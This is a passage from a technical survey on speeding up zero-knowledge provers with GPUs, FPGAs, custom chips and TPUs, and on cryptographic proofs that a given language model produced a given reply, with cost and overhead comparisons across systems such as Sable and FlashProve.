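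Sumcheck is harder to speed up in this way. Each round needs a random number that depends on the previous round, so the rounds must run one after another, and each round halves the table. A table of 16.8 million entries shrinks to 8,192 after 11 rounds, which is fewer than the 10,752 threads that an Nvidia A40 can run at once. The remaining 13 rounds involve little arithmetic, but each adds the fixed delay of starting a job on the GPU. *Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) therefore runs the large rounds on the GPU and the small ones on the ordinary processor.

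### What limits each operation

A GPU can fall short of its peak speed because it runs out of arithmetic units, data arrives from memory too slowly, or threads wait for one another. Xia and colleagues profiled the seven main prover operations, known as kernels, on an Nvidia A100. Their percentages are shares of the best rate they measured on the same card.

| Kernel | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
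| Multi-scalar multiplication | Arithmetic on large numbers | Uses 15–23% of memory bandwidth |
| Sumcheck (degree 2) | Integer instructions | Fills one integer pipeline; uses 31–59% of bandwidth |
| Lookups | Synchronisation and instruction rate | Uses at most 5% of bandwidth |
| Number-theoretic transform | Scattered memory access | Uses 26–39% of bandwidth and 9–17% of integer capacity |
| Reed-Solomon encoding | Memory bandwidth | Uses 74–76% of bandwidth |
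| Hashing (BLAKE3) | Instruction rate | Uses 12% of bandwidth |
| Multiplying long lists of field elements | Memory bandwidth | Uses 88% of bandwidth or more |

Synchronisation limits lookups because the prover often has to invert a long list of field elements. One inversion on a GPU takes about 100 times as long as a multiplication, so the prover multiplies all the elements together, inverts the product once and works back to the individual inverses. Threads that share this job repeatedly have to wait for one another.

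Integer arithmetic limits provers on GPUs because GPU makers have put most of their effort into other kinds of arithmetic. Field elements need exact whole-number arithmetic, and the provers that Verma and colleagues studied do it entirely on 32-bit integer units. The researchers found that one field multiplication took about 2,660 clock cycles on each of eight Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022. The newer cards were faster mainly because they had more multiprocessors, the blocks that contain a GPU's arithmetic units. The L40S has a quarter more multiprocessors than the H100 and was 1.5 times as fast, although the H100 is the stronger chip for training AI models.

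The two research teams disagree about what determines the speed of the number-theoretic transform. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the integer units, but Xia and colleagues found those units mostly idle and attribute it to the order in which the transform reads memory. A version of the transform inside Xia and colleagues' Reed-Solomon encoder, which reads data in sequence, used two to three times as much of the same card's bandwidth. If Xia and colleagues are right, better software could speed up the transform considerably without a new chip.

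### Speeding up one part of a proof

If a step takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup from accelerating one kernel. If a kernel takes 70% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the whole computation becomes 1 / (0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.26, times faster. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make it only about 3.33 times faster, because the other 30% of the work takes as long as before.

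In Groth16 provers, speeding up multi-scalar multiplication has made the number-theoretic transform the bottleneck. Multiplication used to take about 70% of proving time, so engineers concentrated on it, partly through an industry competition called ZPrize. By 2025 the best GPU code ran it up to 800 times as fast as the server, while the transform ran at most 51 times as fast, and only 24 times as fast at the largest size. If the transform originally took the other 30% of the time, speedups of 800 and 24 imply that it should now take 93%. Verma and colleagues measured up to 91%. Much of that time goes to copying data between main memory and the GPU, which the optimised multiplication code does in the background.

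*Chimera* shows the same effect. Xia and colleagues report that it made the sumcheck part of a proof about 8 times as fast but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because the commitments became the next bottleneck.

The part most worth accelerating depends on the prover, as the earlier timings of six provers showed, and also on the input. In VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning, opening commitments takes 47% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 tokens but 26% with 2,048. A chip that reduced the opening time to zero would nearly double the prover's speed in the first case and raise it by about a third in the second.

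Some optimisations can slow a prover down. Xia and colleagues made four successive optimisations to zkLLM, which together reduced the total time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover loaded between steps saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer swapping data to disk saved 1.3. But an algorithm meant to speed up multi-scalar multiplication added 1.3 seconds, because its fixed overhead outweighed its benefits on small inputs. A new way of computing the witness added 2.2 seconds, though it saved 4.8 on another server.

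### Memory capacity

Xia and colleagues found that moving data took at most 8% of proving time wherever they could measure it. The amount of graphics memory was a more serious obstacle. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens used up to 56 gigabytes, so the proof could not run on a 40-gigabyte A100, but it finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 39.9 gigabytes and would barely have fit on the smaller card. Main memory can also run out. DeepProve, another prover for language models, needed 60 gigabytes of it for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024, with a model of only 270 million parameters.

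Spare memory can also make a prover faster. In a multi-scalar multiplication with 67 million points, the prover typically splits each 253-bit number into 11 pieces and does a separate round of additions for each piece. If it stores multiples of the fixed points beforehand, it can merge these rounds. Verma and colleagues calculate that a 24-gigabyte card has enough memory to cut the 11 rounds to four, and an 80-gigabyte card enough to cut them to one.

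### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. It runs at a lower clock speed than a GPU, but an engineer can configure it as a pipeline for one task, with data flowing directly from each stage to the next.

Hirner and colleagues ran the codes behind Brakedown and a related system, Orion, on the U280, an FPGA card already on sale. Encoding with these codes takes little arithmetic but adds up values from scattered places in memory. The team reorganised the code to avoid scattered writes and generated its wiring pattern on the chip instead of reading it from memory. Xia and colleagues report that this made commitments up to 264 times as fast as with Orion's software on an ordinary processor. A complete proof, with another system supplying the remaining steps, became 3.85 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the accelerated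 part had taken about three-quarters of the original time.

Most other FPGA designs speed up multi-scalar multiplication. OPTIMSM, for example, is up to 13 times as fast as earlier FPGA designs, but that figure does not measure its speed against a GPU.

### Custom chips

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its function fixed in silicon, so it can devote nearly all its area to useful arithmetic. However, a new design takes years and a lot of money to manufacture. Academic teams therefore usually stop at a detailed design and simulate its speed.

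The best documented example is NoCap, a chip design that Samardzic, Langowski and colleagues presented in 2024 in *Accelerating Zero-Knowledge Proofs Through Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design*. They used software that converts circuits into a chip layout to evaluate the design for a 14-nanometre manufacturing process. The chip would occupy 46 square millimetres and draw 62 watts. In simulation, it produces proofs 586 times as fast as a 32-core processor and 41 times as fast as PipeZK, an earlier custom design. The host computer still has to compute the witness.

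*Need for zkSpeed* (2025) describes a larger, 366-square-millimetre chip for HyperPlonk, a version of Plonk that replaces the number-theoretic transform with sumcheck. In simulation, the chip is 801 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

Designers also have to guess which kernels future provers will use. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (Mo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the number-theoretic transform with sumcheck in simulations that gave both equal on-chip memory and bandwidth. Sumcheck was generally faster for equations of high degree, while the transform often did better on medium-sized problems of low degree. Many engineers had expected the transform to suit chips better because it can reuse data held on the chip, although sumcheck needs fewer operations.

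Proof systems have also changed so quickly that a chip hard-wired for one system could be obsolete before it ships. Within a few years, many have moved from elliptic curves to hashes and from 256-bit fields to small ones. For this reason, *zkPHIRE* (2025) proposes a programmable sumcheck unit that accepts many kinds of equation, and NoCap runs programs built from general operations such as hashing and modular multiplication.

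The published designs also provide little evidence about proving AI models. Of the twenty accelerators of all kinds that Xia and colleagues review, only three were tested on machine learning, all on convolutional networks, an older type of model used mainly for images. One of the three accelerators, the reconfigurable chip LegoZK, was only simulated. Nine of the twenty mainly target multi-scalar multiplication or the number-theoretic transform, while provers for large language models rely more on sumcheck and lookups. None of the twenty is built around lookups, which took about a third of the estimated proving time for the neural-network layer examined earlier.

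### Tensor cores and TPUs

AI companies already own chips that can do an enormous amount of arithmetic, but most of that capacity is in units that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. These units are called tensor cores on GPUs, and ordinary provers don't use them.

*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds field arithmetic out of low-precision matrix products and rewrites sumcheck and encoding in the same form. The tensor cores multiply while the GPU's ordinary cores reduce the results modulo the prime. On real GPUs, the system proves a circuit with 33.6 million multiplications in 0.215 seconds, 955 times as fast as an ordinary processor and 36 times as fast as the best earlier GPU code.

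That works out at 156 million multiplications a second. NoCap's simulated speed is about 105 million constraints a second, with roughly one multiplication per constraint. The proof systems differ, and a GPU draws far more power than NoCap's 62 watts, but in two years software for chips already on sale had caught up with the projected speed of a small custom chip.

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) devote even more of their area to matrix products. They are poor at carrying digits, which large-number arithmetic requires. Tong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* that the standard method used less than 1% of a TPU's capacity. The team avoided carries by storing each number as its remainders modulo several small numbers. With the moduli 7, 9 and 11, for example, 23 becomes (2, 5, 1) and 17 becomes (3, 8, 6). Multiplying each position separately,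 with no carries between them, gives (6, 40, 6), or (6, 4, 6) after reduction, which represents 23 × 17 = 391. The result still has to be reduced modulo the field's large prime, and the team turned most of that step into an 8-bit matrix product.

Eight TPUs, a number chosen to match the power consumption of a V100 GPU, computed number-theoretic transforms up to 10 times as fast as the GPU. Multi-scalar multiplication took the TPUs about as long as the GPU for 753-bit numbers and longer for 256-bit ones, though these times are estimates. The V100 was nine years old at the time, and the greatest gains came with 753-bit numbers, which are much larger than most current provers use. So far this is evidence that TPUs can run these kernels, but not that they can produce complete proofs more cheaply than a modern GPU.

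### How much of the gain comes from the chip

A new accelerator often arrives together with a new algorithm, and the headline figure combines them. Samardzic and colleagues give enough detail to separate the two. For a proof with about 16 million constraints, PipeZK takes 8.02 seconds and NoCap about 0.15, a ratio of 53. Three things account for it:

- PipeZK leaves part of the proof to an ordinary processor. Its own part takes only 1.43 seconds, so completing the job on the chip is worth a factor of 5.6.
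- NoCap uses a different proof system, Spartan combined with Orion, which needs 4.9 times fewer multiplications than PipeZK's Groth16.
- The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the design of the chip.

The better algorithm is slower on an ordinary processor, where Spartan and Orion take 94 seconds and Groth16 takes 54. Spartan and Orion spend many instructions on control and other operations that take little time on an accelerator. They also gain less from parallel work, running 2.7 times as fast on 32 cores as on one, compared with 5 times for Groth16. NoCap's advantage is therefore about 350 when measured against Groth16 on the processor, instead of 586 against Spartan and Orion. NoCap's proofs are also larger, at 8.1 megabytes compared with 0.2 kilobytes for Groth16. Including transmission at 10 megabytes a second and checking, the total falls from 54 seconds with Groth16 on the processor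 to 1.09 with NoCap, a factor of 50.

The hardware alone also cannot account for the 800-fold gain in multi-scalar multiplication. Verma and colleagues report that a field multiplication takes 2,656 cycles on the A40 and 402 on the server's processors. With 10,752 threads, the GPU would complete about 4 multiplications per cycle, while 256 threads on the server would complete about 0.6. Even if this crude comparison is wrong by a factor of several, most of the gain must come from better algorithms on the GPU or inefficient code on the server. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBearZKP*, argue that existing provers leave much of the potential of ordinary processors unused. If so, many published speed-ups over such processors overstate the accelerator's advantage.

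Changes to software on a fixed chip give cleaner evidence. In each round of sumcheck, the prover takes pairs of entries (u, v) and computes u + p(v − u) for p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each value is the previous one plus v − u, so the prover can use additions instead of multiplying every time, and additions take far less work in a 256-bit field. In *zkDuel*, Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) found that this change alone made such kernels 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast on the same GPU.

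Ethproofs reports that during 2025 most teams cut the time to generate a full proof of an Ethereum block on a single GPU from 16 minutes to under one. Many also moved to newer cards that year, but one generation of hardware probably explains only a small part of a sixteenfold gain.

### Price, energy and the overhead factor

A faster chip reduces the overhead factor only if it speeds up proving more than native execution. If a new GPU rents for the same price and halves the time for both, both cost half as much and the factor stays the same. For AI models, the factor can even rise. If the new GPU runs a model three times as fast but does integer arithmetic only 1.5 times as fast, the proof becomes a third cheaper but its overhead factor doubles. A custom proving chip lowers the factor because it doesn't speed up native execution, and a prover that uses tensor cores benefits when manufacturers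 improve them for AI.

Dollar costs have problems of their own. Cloud prices vary between places and soon go out of date. In December 2025, Ethproofs therefore announced a move to energy per proof, which anyone can estimate without knowing what an operator pays:

energy = number of GPUs × rated power × proving time.

(The published version of the formula is labelled in kilowatt-hours, but with power in watts it gives watt-hours.)

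OpenVM 2.1 proves an average Ethereum block in 5.0 seconds on four RTX 5090s, each rated at 575 watts. At their rated power, the GPUs use 11,500 joules, or 3.2 watt-hours. A faster run on 16 GPUs uses 6.1 watt-hours. If a processor core drawing 10 watts could run the block in 0.2 seconds, the overhead factor on four GPUs would be almost 6,000 in energy but only 100 in processor-seconds. These energy figures are estimates, since a GPU does not always draw its rated power and the rest of the computer uses energy too.

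Comparing hardware by measured energy can also give very different results from comparing it by speed. The table compares the A40 with the server in Verma and colleagues' experiments.

| Input size | Multi-scalar multiplication: times faster | Times less energy | Number-theoretic transform: times faster | Times less energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 53 | 2.7 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 2^20 | 176 | 28 | 35 | 3.2 |
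| 2^22 | 408 | 103 | 51 | 3.3 |
| 2^26 | 800 | 398 | 24 | 3.6 |

The GPU runs the transform up to 51 times as fast but cuts energy use by at most a factor of 3.6. It therefore helps operators who face deadlines much more than those who want to lower their electricity bills.

Energy use is still a poor measure of the full cost of proving, because it leaves out the cost of buying the hardware. OpenVM's April 2026 record took 75 GPU-seconds per block, or about 12 watt-hours at rated power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about an eighth of a cent, while Axiom reported a cost of one cent for the whole proof.

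## Proving that a language model produced an answer

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that you can't reliably tell which model wrote a reply from its quality, but a proof can show that a particular model produced it. In 2024, such a proof took 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. By November 2026, a single GPU could prove a pass through a model with 32 billion parameters in a minute and a half, which is still about 50 to 90 times as long as running the model.

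### What the proof states

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Each proof then states that the committed model, given this prompt, produced this output.

Models usually choose each token at random from a list of likely candidates, so the statement also has to fix the random choices. Otherwise the provider could keep drawing until it got a reply it liked. In Sable, Solberg's prover, the client sends a random number along with the prompt, and a hash of that number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings becomes the seed. The model gives each candidate token a whole-number weight. Suppose three candidates have weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which add up to 7,168. If the seed yields the fraction 0.7, then 0.7 × 7,168 ≈ 5,018, which falls in the second token's share, from 4,096 to 6,143. The server must output that token. (It could still refuse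 to answer until a client happens to send a number that suits it, so clients should count refusals.)

The statement includes the rule for when a reply ends. Without that rule, the first half of a valid reply would also be valid, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short.

Sable's client needs access to every token the model processed, including any system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before the user's text). Commercial providers often keep these instructions secret, and some also hide the model's reasoning. A proof for such a service would have to cover the hidden text without revealing it.

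FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, proves much less about a reply by default. Given a window of 1,024 tokens, it proves which token the model ranks highest as the next one. According to Solberg, an optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it does not detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

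### Why the model has to become an exact integer function

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format BF16, which many language models use, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Chips usually compute long sums in a more precise format, but the same thing happens there on a smaller scale. The order of addition on a GPU may change with its software or with the number of requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same question even when set to always pick the most likely token, as can open-source software run on one's own hardware. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny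 difference can change which one is picked, and every later token then depends on different text.

To prove a floating-point computation, the provider would first have to fix the order of every sum, which current GPU software doesn't do. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with an integer version, and the provider has to serve that version to its customers.

Sable gives each row of activations (the numbers passed between layers) one power-of-two scale, the smallest that fits the whole row into Sable's range of −127 to 127. The row (1000, −304, 20) needs a scale of 8 and becomes (125, −38, 3), which stands for (1000, −304, 24). The largest entry is unchanged, but the smallest is off by a fifth. To limit such errors, the conversion program first applies a fixed rotation to the model's internal coordinates, which spreads unusually large values over many entries without changing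 the original model's function.

Matrix products of these integers are exact regardless of the order in which the chip adds the terms, and the model rescales each sum only once, at the end. Converting a 32-billion-parameter model takes under four minutes on one GPU.

The integer function has no defined output if certain intermediate values grow too large. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences of repeated tokens, random bytes and other unusual input. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct one, and the server could then decline to answer.

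### What exactness does to accuracy

The table compares Sable's version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B with the original and two common 8-bit versions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

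| Version | Perplexity | Same first choice as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (BF16) | 5.15 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 5.19 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer, not provable | 5.23 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 5.58 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable raises perplexity by 8.3%, compared with 0.7% for FP8. Its most likely token differs from the original model's at about one position in seven, so on text like this it would soon start writing a different reply. FP8 would also diverge, after about 22 tokens on average. Exam scores fall by much less than one might expect from these figures, since many different replies can be correct.

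Conversion can still change a model's behaviour in ways that scores don't show. With another model, Qwen3-32B, the integer version began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a rambling, step-by-step style, while the original did so in 92, and answers in that style were correct less often. The proof covers only the integer version, so anyone who has tested the original has to test the integer version too.

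Greater precision in attention would recover part of the loss but make proofs slower, as described earlier. Better conversion can help without slowing them. Attention multiplies "queries" by "keys", and Sable can split the available precision between them in different ways. Solberg chose the split separately for each group of attention heads, which reduced the rise in perplexity from 8.6% to 6.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 4.1% to 1.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The proof took the same time and stayed the same size.

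FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original rank different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than Sable's, but they were measured on a different model, and FlashProve reports no scores on exams or other tasks.

Serving an integer model also affects speed, even before anyone makes a proof. For one request at a time, Sable's serving software generates 27.5 tokens a second, while SGLang, a widely used serving program, generates 25.3 in FP8. With 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, SGLang in FP8 is 1.7 times as fast overall. Some of that gap comes from Solberg's less polished software, which reads prompts two at a time.

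In *FlashProve-Next*, a project independent of Anthropic, Song (2026) objects to integer models altogether. If a provider serves the ordinary floating-point model but proves an integer one, the two will sometimes disagree, and the provider then cannot prove a reply it computed honestly. The failure also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden values.

Song's alternative leaves the floating-point model unchanged and records its intermediate results. A prover then shows that a random sample of blocks is correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the probability that *k* checks all miss it is at most (1 − σ)^k. Each check starts from its block's recorded input, so small errors don't build up across layers.

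Despite this guarantee, a provider could skip almost half of the work in every reply and still pass at the default threshold of σ = 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as long. Proofs are also still slow with sampling. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, even at a weaker security setting.

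### The first provers for language models

Researchers began with small networks. In 2021 zkCNN applied sumcheck to convolutional networks, and other systems compiled models into circuits for general-purpose SNARKs. zkLLM (2024) was the first of these provers to handle a language model of useful size. It proved one pass of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100. Before that, it took 986 seconds to make a one-time commitment to the weights. The proof hid the weights and was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

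Several later systems ran on ordinary processors and proved much smaller models. zkGPT (2025) proved GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the input was 32 tokens long, which works out to 0.68 seconds per token. In tests by zkGPT's developers, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on the same model.

DeepProve proves a whole generated reply in one pass instead of proving the growing text again for each new token. Its peak rates are 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2 and 86 with the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used DeepProve to test different number formats, reports a proving time of 104 seconds for a 16-token GPT-2 input. That is 6.5 seconds per token, about 19 times the 0.34 seconds that the peak rate implies. Different hardware and settings may explain some of the gap, but short inputs are also inefficient.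 Increasing the input from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, so most of the time for a short input must be fixed overhead.

### What a proof of 4,096 tokens costs

Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The sequence consists of a 4,080-token prompt and a 16-token reply. At a public price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens.

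Proving four sequences together takes 253 seconds and lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per sequence, because they share the work of opening the weights. But the proof reveals some of each sequence's internal values, so a provider must either combine only requests from the same client or give the proof only to an auditor who may see them all. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents. A sequence of about 32,000 tokens exhausts this GPU's memory.

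For the 4,096-token proof, Solberg reports an overhead factor of 50 relative to Sable's own serving software and about 90 relative to SGLang in FP8. Other reasonable baselines give very different factors. The last two rows of the table use a 512-token reply after a 4,096-token prompt. Their 104-second proving time is an estimate that assumes the same time per token.

| Baseline | Native GPU time per request | Factor |
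|---|---|---|
| Sable's software: prompt and 16 new tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| FP8: prompt and 16 new tokens | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| FP8: prompt only | 0.46 s | 200 |
| FP8: 512 new tokens, one request at a time | 20.7 s | 5 |
| FP8: 512 new tokens, 32 requests at once | 1.40 s | 74 |

The factor of 5 is low mostly because the GPU sits idle for much of the time when it generates text for one user. For each token, it reads all the weights from memory and does very little arithmetic with them. The prover avoids this inefficiency because it processes the finished text in one pass. A busy provider reads the weights once for many users at a time, so 74 is the more realistic figure for a provider that watches its costs.

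The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, thousands of times as large as the text the model produced. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. An auditor with a suitable GPU can rerun such a model, and because the integer function is exact, the rerun must match the reply token for token. One pass over the finished text takes about 1.3 seconds and costs less than a tenth of a cent. The proof costs as much as 70 reruns, so it is worth making only if many people want to check the same reply or the person checking has no suitable GPU.

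### A larger model with hidden weights

FlashProve hides the weights. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and each token passes through only a few. A token uses about 16 billion parameters, and the prover's work grows with that number instead of the full 400 billion. The prover keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU one layer at a time. It needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

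The prover processes 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together and produces a separate proof for each request. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 for a batch of 24, but 17 for a single request. A batch of one therefore takes 59 seconds and a batch of 24 takes 221. Each batch has a fixed overhead of about 52 seconds, plus about 7 seconds per request.

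The model read most of these tokens rather than writing them. In the default mode, each window checks one output token and takes the GPU about nine seconds. If an H100 also rented for $2.50 an hour, each window would cost 0.64 cents, or about $6 per million tokens, well below Sable's $16. But proving a 500-token reply one token at a time would take 500 windows and cost about $3.20. The optional mode avoids this by covering the stored reply with a single proof, but it uses the weaker test described above.

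The proof for each request is 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so extra threads help little. The provider must also commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes. One commitment serves about 16 million requests, presumably because each proof uses up some of the randomness that masks the weights. This limit is a minor burden, since one GPU would need almost five years to prove that many requests.

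FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, another common serving program, running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s. At the heaviest load tested, the factor was 94. Sable's factor of 50 is not directly comparable, because Song describes the FlashProve baseline as the time to read the prompt, with no generation. Measured against FP8 in the same way, Sable's factor is about 200 for one sequence and 140 for each of four. FlashProve therefore has the lower overhead on this measure, and it also hides the weights. Its overhead is lower partly because its texts are shorter, and attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens.

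The team also wrote machine-checked proofs in Lean that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and hides the weights. A slow reference verifier, also written in Lean, provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code describe the same system, and people still have to compare them by hand. The code that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A mistake there could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights, but it could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

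### Cost per parameter and token

To compare models of different sizes, Solberg divides proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

803 s / (13 × 10^9 × 2,048) ≈ 30 × 10^−12 s,

or 30 picoseconds. For a mixture of experts, only the parameters that a token uses count.

The table also includes Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls these alpha results. Its system accepts at most about 16,000 tokens and also converts matrix products to integers. The company describes both limits as temporary. The last column for Attestable and DeepProve comes from their published speeds.

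| System and model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Factor and baseline | What the proof checks | Weights hidden? | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMa-2 | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | – | One pass over a text | Yes | 30 |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 0.124 billion | – | Processor only | 0.34 s per token | – | A whole reply | – | 2,800 |
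| Attestable, Gemma 4 | 31 billion | – | H100 | 0.019 s per token | – | – | Yes, according to the company | 0.61 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 72–94, FP8 prompt reading | One next token per window | Yes | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 50, own software; 90, FP8 | A whole reply | No | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 45, own software | Four whole replies | No | 0.48 |
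| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 17, own software | A whole reply | No | 6.3 |

With Qwen2.5-32B, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM. This is partly because Sable's newer GPU has 3.5 times as many cores and a higher clock speed. Dropping zero knowledge may also have helped Sable, although FlashProve and Attestable keep it and reach similar speeds. All three recent systems take roughly half to three-quarters of a picosecond per parameter and token in most of their tests, though they use different chips and designs.

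DeepProve's figure is thousands of times higher, partly because DeepProve runs on ordinary processors and partly because GPT-2 is small. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the number of values the prover must commit to grows mostly in proportion to the width. GPT-2 is 768 numbers wide and Qwen2.5-32B is 5,120, so GPT-2 has six to seven times as many committed values per parameter.

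Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a mixture of experts, is a case where this measure can be misleading. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion per token. Sable proves it slightly faster than it proves Qwen2.5-32B, but the time per active parameter is nine times as high because the prover still has to open the commitment to all the weights and attention doesn't shrink along with the experts. The overhead factor of 17 is misleadingly low because Sable's serving software runs this model very slowly, at 0.2 seconds per new token. The factor is 41 when proving time is compared with only the time to read the prompt.

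### Why the factor is still near 50

Qwen2.5-32B does about 32.5 billion multiply-adds per token, or 1.33 × 10^14 for 4,096 tokens. With the shortcut for matrix products, the prover doesn't have to account for each one separately. It commits to only 8.3 × 10^10 values, one for every 1,600 multiply-adds. If committing to a value and proving it took as long as a multiply-add, the proof would add less than 0.1% to the running time.

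But the prover spends far longer on each value. Sable's serving software reads the 4,096 tokens in 1.30 seconds, so the GPU completes about 100 trillion multiply-adds a second. The proof takes 92.5 seconds, or 1.1 nanoseconds per committed value, and in that time the GPU could have done about 114,000 multiply-adds. The factor relative to reading the tokens is therefore

114,000 / 1,600 ≈ 71.

It falls to 50 when the baseline includes generating the 16 new tokens, which is slow on the GPU but adds almost nothing to the proof.

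Multiply-adds take so little time because they run on the tensor cores, while the work on committed values runs on the GPU's slower general integer units. The prover also uses each of these values in 1.3 lookups on average. In a profile of eight layers, committing took 17% of the time, proving the equations and lookups 64%, and the final openings 19%.

Attention adds more to the prover's work as texts get longer. The prover commits to values for pairs of tokens in each of 40 heads across 64 layers. These make up about a quarter of all committed values at 4,096 tokens and more than half at 16,384. In some newer models, most layers attend only to nearby earlier tokens, which would remove most of these values.

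Better software could lower the factor somewhat. Solberg's cost model predicts 38 seconds for the 4,096-token proof on this GPU, which would reduce the factor to 20. Sable is slower than that partly because each layer involves about 3,800 very small sumcheck rounds, and each round takes at least 12 microseconds however little arithmetic it contains. Waiting for the host computer to start each job used to take even more time. Recording the jobs for one layer and replaying them for the others cut an earlier version's proving time from 133 seconds to 106.

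A zkVM would be far slower than Sable because it has no shortcut for matrix products. The earlier estimate for OpenVM was 3.7 hours per token for a model of this size, compared with 23 milliseconds for Sable. At eight instructions per multiply-add, the zkVM would have to prove about 13,000 instructions for each value that Sable commits to, and each instruction takes about 46 times as long to prove as Sable takes per value, which makes the zkVM roughly 590,000 times slower. Its overhead would be a factor of about 40 million relative to the GPU's normal speed at reading a prompt. The zkVM's published factor of 155 is much lower because its baseline is a single processor core running the same instructions.

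Sable also doesn't have to track instructions and memory as a zkVM does, but it needs new circuits when the model's architecture changes. To support Qwen3, Solberg had to add circuits for an extra normalisation step and for choosing among experts. For each addition, Solberg had to show separately that no value could wrap around the field, and in two places an easy mistake would have let a forged result pass.

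## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference covers one pass through a model with fixed weights. Each training step runs such a pass, works out how to improve the weights and updates them, and training often takes many thousands of steps. Researchers have proved single fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but nobody has yet proved the pre-training of a large model, in which it starts with random weights and learns from a huge body of text.

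### Why training is harder to prove

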